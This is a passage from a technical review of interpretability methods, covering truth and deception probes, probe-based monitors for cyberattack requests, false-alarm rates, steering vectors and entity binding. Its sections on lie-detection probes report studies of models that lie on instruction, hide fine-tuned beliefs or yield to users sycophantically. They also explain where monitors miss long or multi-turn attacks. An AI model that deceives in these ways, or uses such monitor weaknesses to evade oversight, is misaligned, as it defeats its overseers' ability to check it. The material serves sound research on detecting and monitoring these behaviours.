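|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Australia | true | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The probe classifies every statement of the original form correctly but gets every negated one wrong, because most of its score comes from the second entry. If the researcher computes the means from all four sentences, the second entry averages out and the direction becomes (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

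Real models behave much like this. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes one direction that points from false to true in both affirmative and negated sentences, and another that reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes the two directions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the mixture depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, it worked on both kinds of statement. Testing the probe only on held-out cities in the same affirmative template could not have shown which layers fail on negation.

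### Truth probes on other kinds of statement

Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") transferred well to statements about the meaning of Spanish words, classifying them with over 95 percent accuracy in the two larger Llama 2 models. They also checked whether the probes were only detecting probable text. Truth and probability are positively correlated in the affirmative city statements (0.85) but negatively correlated in the negated ones (−0.63). Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets with a negative correlation, so the truth probes must use more than probability.

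Later work found limits even for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for one trained on lists of five. The longer lists therefore do produce a readable signal, but in a different direction from the one the first probe uses. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the best direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

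*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one type generally worked on the others, but they failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

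A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, so a general direction does exist. But its training data included every domain, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would do on a new kind of lie.

The team could explain nearly all the differences in transfer by comparing the directions of two probes, a and b:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance of the test data, so directions along which the data barely varies contribute little to the measure. It accounted for 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. It is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because *b* is a probe trained on the new domain, and anyone with enough labels to train *b* can use them to test *a* directly.

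### Probes for deceptive answers

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They reported that it detected at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and traced this result to a problem with the threshold. The method as described averages the probe's scores over each response and sets the threshold so that 1 percent of ordinary responses exceed it. The released code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all responses. With the correct threshold, the same kind of probe detected 73.2 percent of the lies in a set of role-play scenarios.

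Cooney and colleagues also tried the probe on models fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on the original models prompted to lie to 0.52 on the fine-tuned models, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe therefore still ranked many lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on other text no longer separated the two well. These results depend on the fine-tuned models really holding the hidden beliefs. The researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning mentioned the belief, which is good evidence that the models held it but doesn't prove it.

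Another weakness of many deception datasets is that the prompt reveals the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther. They first scored each answer with the prompt that had produced it. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed which answer was false.

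A separate test set truth against obedience. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, and the probe compares the correct "(13)" with the obedient but wrong "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, for four of the eight earlier probes and the team's own:

| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
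| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus instructions to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The second and third probes fall below chance once both answers share a prompt. Their training prompts also revealed the label, so they may have learned to recognise the instruction. The "Did you lie?" probe may have another problem, because a character who believes the Earth is flat would be lying if they said it was round.

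Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that obedience explains many of the failures. This can't be the whole explanation, since the first and fourth probes fail the obedience test badly but hardly change when the answers share a prompt. Obeying a formatting rule and staying in character may look different inside the model.

### Training data that breaks the pattern

The most direct remedy is to add training examples that have the property without the features that usually accompany it, or those features without the property. Marks and Tegmark did this by adding negated statements, and average accuracy on other datasets rose. Similarly, the training data for the new probe in the table above includes questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so the true answer goes against the prompt and is improbable. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because its training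 data targets the confusion between truth and obedience. Its score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence, since no such characters appeared in training.

This remedy requires someone to guess what the probe might confuse with the property. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the team's tests for known confusions almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when the answers shared a prompt, so something those tests didn't cover must have caused the low score.

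A broader approach is to collect many kinds of example without naming the confusions in advance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a dataset of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and tested probes on long transcripts of AI agents at work. Performance kept improving as the training set grew to its full size of about 153,000 conversations. However, every smaller training set also drew equally on all 28 sources, so the experiment does not show how much the variety contributed.

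More varied training data doesn't always improve a probe. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on a more varied set of deceptive prompts, and its median balanced accuracy across 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose on some models and fell on others.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that plain logistic regression on the activations generalised better than probes built from sparse-autoencoder features. It compared them on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language or naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Using these features had seemed a plausible remedy because a recognisable feature might depend less on wording than a direction fitted to one dataset. As the previous section showed, a feature's description can also be wrong away from its strongest activations,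 so a sensible label does not guarantee that the feature will transfer.

### Pooling over long inputs

A probe scores each token, and the researcher has to combine these scores into one for the whole text. How they are combined hardly matters on short templates, but it can determine whether a probe works at all on long inputs. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 200-token prompt, but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful request.

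Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this effect with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and ordinary ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. All figures are percentages:

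| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest single tokens | 15.3 | 30.5 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Learned weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 29.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

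Averaging the scores of all tokens misses nearly every long attack. Taking the highest scores catches these attacks but causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, and any one of them may score high by accident. One variant falsely flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

The method in the fourth row is a compromise, which the team calls a max of rolling means:

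score = max over t of ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ), for j = t − 9, …, t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is a weight that the probe learns. Several neighbouring tokens usually have to score high together, so one odd token distorts the result less. The probe does nearly as well as the one trained on long prompts, while training on long prompts raised the cost 22-fold.

However, the long attacks were synthetic, made by inserting a short harmful request before, after or between the repositories. This construction suits a method that detects a single suspicious passage. Multi-turn attacks, in which the purpose emerges gradually, were harder to detect. The fourth probe missed more than a quarter of them, even though its training data included such conversations.

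Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes that read many tokens outperformed linear probes that read one token only in some models. On their agent transcripts, the two many-token designs scored 0.98 with Kimi K3, the largest model they tested, and the single-token linear probes scored 0.89. On the other larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of each other.

### Held-out sources and thresholds

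As in the transfer tests for circuits, Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on text from a new source. Their ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and their test prompts from another. They set the probes' thresholds using prompts unrelated to programming, then tested on programming prompts, which are easier to mistake for cyberattacks.

They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

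weighted error = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights reflect how often each kind of prompt occurs and how much each mistake matters.

### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a probe's alarms are false when the property is rare, as with the matches of a feature description in the previous section. The ten-token probe in the table caught 91.4 percent of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7 percent of short ordinary prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In a million prompts, the probe would then find about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. The general formula is

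share of alarms that are real = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where r is the share of attacks caught, f is the false-positive rate and b is the share of prompts that are attacks. In this example, only 1.3 percent of the alarms are real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent without the probe missing more attacks. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, a researcher would need to run the probe on about 33,000 randomly sampled ordinary prompts without a single false alarm. A test set of a few hundred harmless examples is too small to distinguish a probe with this rate from one that would overwhelm its users with false alarms.

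Scoring a long transcript step by step makes the problem worse. If each step has a 1 percent false-positive rate and errors are independent, an honest transcript of 100 steps has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

A second check can help because the probe has already removed most of the traffic. If a reviewer rejects 99 percent of the 7,000 false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the 91 real alarms, about 70 false and 82 real ones remain. The reviewer could be a slower language model, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe. Kramár and colleagues tested a related design that sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8 percent of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

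### Steering directions on varied inputs

A steering direction can have the right average effect and still fail on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that superficial biases could strongly influence how well steering worked on each input. Steering directions often carried over to new prompts, but for several concepts they stopped working after reasonable changes in wording.

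*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for warning signs in the training pairs. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, one of its measures is

agreement = average over pairs of cos(dᵢ, θ)

Steering tends to be more reliable when agreement is high, and when the activations for the two opposite behaviours form clearly separate groups.

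A direction can have high agreement on a template and still mostly encode the wrong feature. In the two-feature example, every affirmative pair has the same difference, (2, 4), so agreement is a perfect 1, even though the direction mostly encodes which cities and countries belong together. Adding negated pairs, whose difference is (2, −4), gives the better direction (2, 0) but lowers agreement to 0.45. It therefore makes sense to measure agreement on pairs as varied as the text on which the direction will be used.

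Good classification doesn't guarantee good steering either. Marks and Tegmark took directions from statements about cities and added them to false statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A difference-of-means direction from probable and improbable text, without truth labels, scored 0.70. Truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated in these statements, so successful steering here doesn't show that a direction represents truth.

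Ying and colleagues found that domain-specific directions steered the model towards correct answers better than the general direction, which made performance slightly worse. The direction that detects falsehoods in the widest range of text may therefore be a poor choice for changing the model's answers. Anyone steering on natural text should test the direction's steering effect separately, and report how many inputs it moves the wrong way as well as the average effect.

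## A worked case: entity binding from short lists to long text

Entity binding is the task of recalling which item is in which container. If a prompt puts the key in box D and the rose in box C and then ends with "Box D contains the", the model should answer "key". Researchers have tested this task on lists of two and twenty items and on prompts of 10,000 tokens, which makes it useful for tracking how well one explanation holds as inputs get longer. Early studies concluded that models find the answer by its position in the list, but on longer lists this explains only part of what they do.

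### The account from short lists

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about one person's city. They proposed that the model gives each pair a numbered tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both members:

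activation at "Bob" = vector for Bob + name tag 2

activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country tag 2

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag has the same number.

They tested this in LLaMA-30B by estimating the average difference between tags 1 and 2 and using it to exchange the tags on the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, as expected if the model now pairs Alice with Thailand. Exchanging the tags on the names as well restored it to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

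The tags don't record where a word stands in the text. When the researchers swapped the position information of the two names, the answers hardly changed. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later traced the tags to a small set of directions that mainly encode order. In this account, "position" therefore means an item's place in the list (first, second or third), however many tokens lie in between.

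Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, moved to lists of seven boxes and found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. The circuit and the full model both got only 66 percent of prompts right, compared with 14 percent for guessing. To find out what the heads carry, the team patched them between prompts with different contents. In one example, the question in the first prompt is about the third box, which holds a computer, and the question in the second is about the first of three different boxes. If a head carries position, patching it from the first prompt into the second should make the model name the third object in the second prompt. About 70 percent of the heads in two of the circuit's four groups carried position, and the team concluded that the model mainly uses position to keep track of the objects.

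### Three ways to find an item

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 clauses. In Gemma-2 2B, position alone still determined the answer for the first and last clauses, but it accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour in the middle. They identified two further mechanisms:

- **Lexical:** the model carries the word in the question to the end of the prompt and looks for the clause that contains it. Asked which box the key is in, it looks for "key".
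- **Reflexive:** the model carries a pointer to the answer itself and then follows it.

A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The key is in box D", "key" comes before "D", so the model can't store "D" at "key" for a later question about box D to match. Instead, the model stores a pointer back to "key" at "D". When the question mentions box D, the model retrieves this pointer and uses it to find "key".

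Experiments that block attention support this difference. When the answer came first in its clause, blocking attention from the word in the question to its earlier mention and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6 percent. When the answer came later and the model could use the lexical mechanism, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even with attention blocked from the word in the question to every item in the list.

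### Prompts that make the mechanisms disagree

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so correct answers can't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts on which the mechanisms give different answers:

| Prompt | List | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | bottle in C, pen in A, ball in Q, rock in N | Which box is the rock in? |
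| Counterfactual | bottle in Q, ball in A, pen in C, rock in N | Which box is the pen in? |

They run the counterfactual prompt, copy the residual stream at its last token, and patch it into the original run. They do this at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer then depends on what the copied vector carries:

- If it carries a position, the answer is Q, because the pen is third in the counterfactual list and the third box in the original is Q.
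- If it carries the word "pen", the answer is A, the pen's box in the original.
- If it carries a pointer to the counterfactual answer, the answer is C.
- If patching has no effect, the answer remains N.

The third case has a flaw, because the copied vector might contain the answer "C" itself instead of a pointer to it. A control experiment tested for this using counterfactual answers that don't appear in the original prompt. When patched at the chosen layer, the model didn't give these answers, as expected if it had received a pointer with nothing to point to. When patched one layer later, it did, because by then the vector contained the answer.

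Many answers in the middle of long lists matched none of these predictions. They clustered around the position the patch specified, so the position signal remains but is too blurred to pick out one clause. Of the other two mechanisms, the model mostly uses the reflexive one when the answer comes first in its clause, the lexical one when it comes last, and both when it falls in between.

This result also suggests why the 2024 study found only position. Its two prompts had no boxes or objects in common, so a pointer to "computer" had nothing to point to after patching. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual prompt so that the lexical or reflexive mechanism pointed to a word missing from the original prompt, the model relied on position alone. The 2024 study ran separate tests for the box label and the object, but its object test also used objects missing from the other prompt,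 so it couldn't have detected a reflexive pointer.

### The combined model

The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each clause i a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is a quadratic function of i_P, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each 1{…} equals 1 for the selected clause and 0 for the others. The weights w are fitted to the data, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

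In the example above, i_P = 3, i_L = 2 and i_R = 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the position term gives boxes C, A, Q and N scores of 0.3, 1.2, 2.0 and 1.2. The lexical term adds 1.5 to A and the reflexive term adds 0.2 to C. The totals are 0.5, 2.7, 2.0 and 1.2, which softmax converts to probabilities of 6, 55, 27 and 12 percent. A has the highest probability partly because its clause is next to Q's, which has the highest position score.

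To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a 20-clause list, and averaged the resulting probabilities for each combination. They used 70 percent of the combinations for fitting and half of the rest for testing. They measured the match between the formula's distribution p and the model's distribution q as

similarity = 1 − ½ · [KL(p, m) + KL(q, m)], where m is the average of p and q

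With logarithms to base 2, this is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives the results for Gemma-2 2B on sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano", depending on whether the question asks for the person, the music or the instrument:

| Version of the formula | Person (first) | Music (second) | Instrument (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
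| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, all on one clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper contrasts its average of 0.95 with 0.44 for the earlier account, which puts all the probability on one clause. That comparison makes the new mechanisms look more important than they are, because blurring the position alone raises the average to 0.76. The two added mechanisms account for the remaining rise to 0.95.

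The 95 percent agreement reported in the abstract is a similarity between averages over many prompts, computed only for the 20 candidate answers. Errors on individual prompts can cancel, so the figure doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95 percent of answers. The formula is also flexible, with 44 fitted numbers for a 20-clause list. But it was tested on combinations not used for fitting, and the similarity was between 0.92 and 0.96 in all four fits (two models on two tasks).

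### From templates to filler text

The intervention gave the same general pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the models on the full set of ten, which ranged from laboratory experiments to Python dictionaries. The pattern also held in two models when the wording of each clause was chosen at random from 12 versions, such as "is stored in box" and "ended up in box".

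Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-clause list. The results changed little, which shows that the number of items matters more than the length of the text.

For the longest test, they wrote 1,000 filler sentences and put up to 500 tokens of filler between clauses. In Gemma-2 2B, the mixture of mechanisms changed little up to about ten times the original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and position determined slightly more of the answers, although the position signal became more blurred. At 10,000 tokens, the position signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. They suggest that this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. They report how often each mechanism determined the answer in these prompts, but not how well the fitted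 formula predicts the probabilities.

Several decisions helped the account hold up under these changes. The researchers patched only the last token, which every prompt has, so they didn't need to match positions across sentences of different lengths. They defined position by the order of the clauses, which filler doesn't change. They also examined the answers that fitted none of their mechanisms instead of discarding them, and so found that position becomes blurred. Because their explanation concerns what information the model uses, it can still hold if the edges that carry this information differ between prompts.

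The filler prompts are still far from text that people write. The filler sentences were deliberately chosen to contain nothing to keep track of, such as "this is a known fact". Each item appears in one clause, never moves, and has the same name in the question. In an invented message such as "Mary was going to bring the cake, but John has the car, so he'll take it and she'll do drinks", the cake changes hands, pronouns replace the names, and it isn't clear what would count as the second item. The test also depends on the template, because making a counterfactual prompt means moving items between interchangeable clauses.

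### Later tests

The balance between the mechanisms depends on how a model represents token positions. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching on 22 models with lists of 20 items. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models that apply rotary position encoding (which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens) the same way in every layer. In the other nine, whose layers differ in how they treat position, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common. Position's share ranged from 65 percent in Qwen2.5-72B to 22 percent in a small Gemma-4 model.

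These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared small models trained with the same settings. Removing position encoding from the layers that attend to the whole text, and limiting the other layers to nearby tokens, lowered the ratio of positional to other answers from 0.30 to 0.14. Limiting attention alone didn't lower it. All three mechanisms therefore appear in newer designs, but weights fitted on one model may be wrong for another. Training data may matter too, since *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that text-only models bound objects by position, while models also trained on images mainly matched their content.

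In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) makes a stronger claim for position. When a question asks about one of several facts, Zhou argues, the model keeps track of whether that fact came first, second or later in the text, and the name in the question plays no part in this. Zhou measured how the last token's activation changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average change to the last token's activation when the question is about the first fact in a new list should make the model answer with the second.

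With four facts, changes of this kind produced the intended answer in 84.1 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9 percent in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the rates fell to 44.5, 42.4 and 14.0 percent. So part of the position signal carries over to more varied text, but its effect can be much weaker there.

Zhou also tested text in which a name and its fact have different positions. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", for example, Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. The model's activations matched the fact's position rather than the name's in at least 96 percent of such cases.

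These results are consistent with the mixture of mechanisms, because lists of four facts have only a short middle, and averaging over lists with different names removes most of what a lexical or reflexive mechanism would use. The experiment can show that position is enough to change many answers, but not that the model doesn't use the name.

Rai and colleagues found that in Qwen, the circuit for the first of eight items transferred poorly to the last, scoring only 0.27. This is harder to fit into the account, because if position dominates at both ends of a list, we might expect the circuits for the first and last items to be the most alike. Instead, edge overlap fell steadily with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring items to 0.41 for the first and last. The model may use different edges to carry different positions, but nobody has yet tested this by running both methods on the same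 prompts.

Researchers have also begun to study objects that move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found a similar weakness in the middle of the prompt for a signal in CodeLlama-13B that an object is present. For a signal that the object has been removed, interventions at the object itself worked about equally well throughout the prompt. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies two boxes swapping contents, but it uses only single-token objects and one swap per prompt, and leaves more natural stories to future work.
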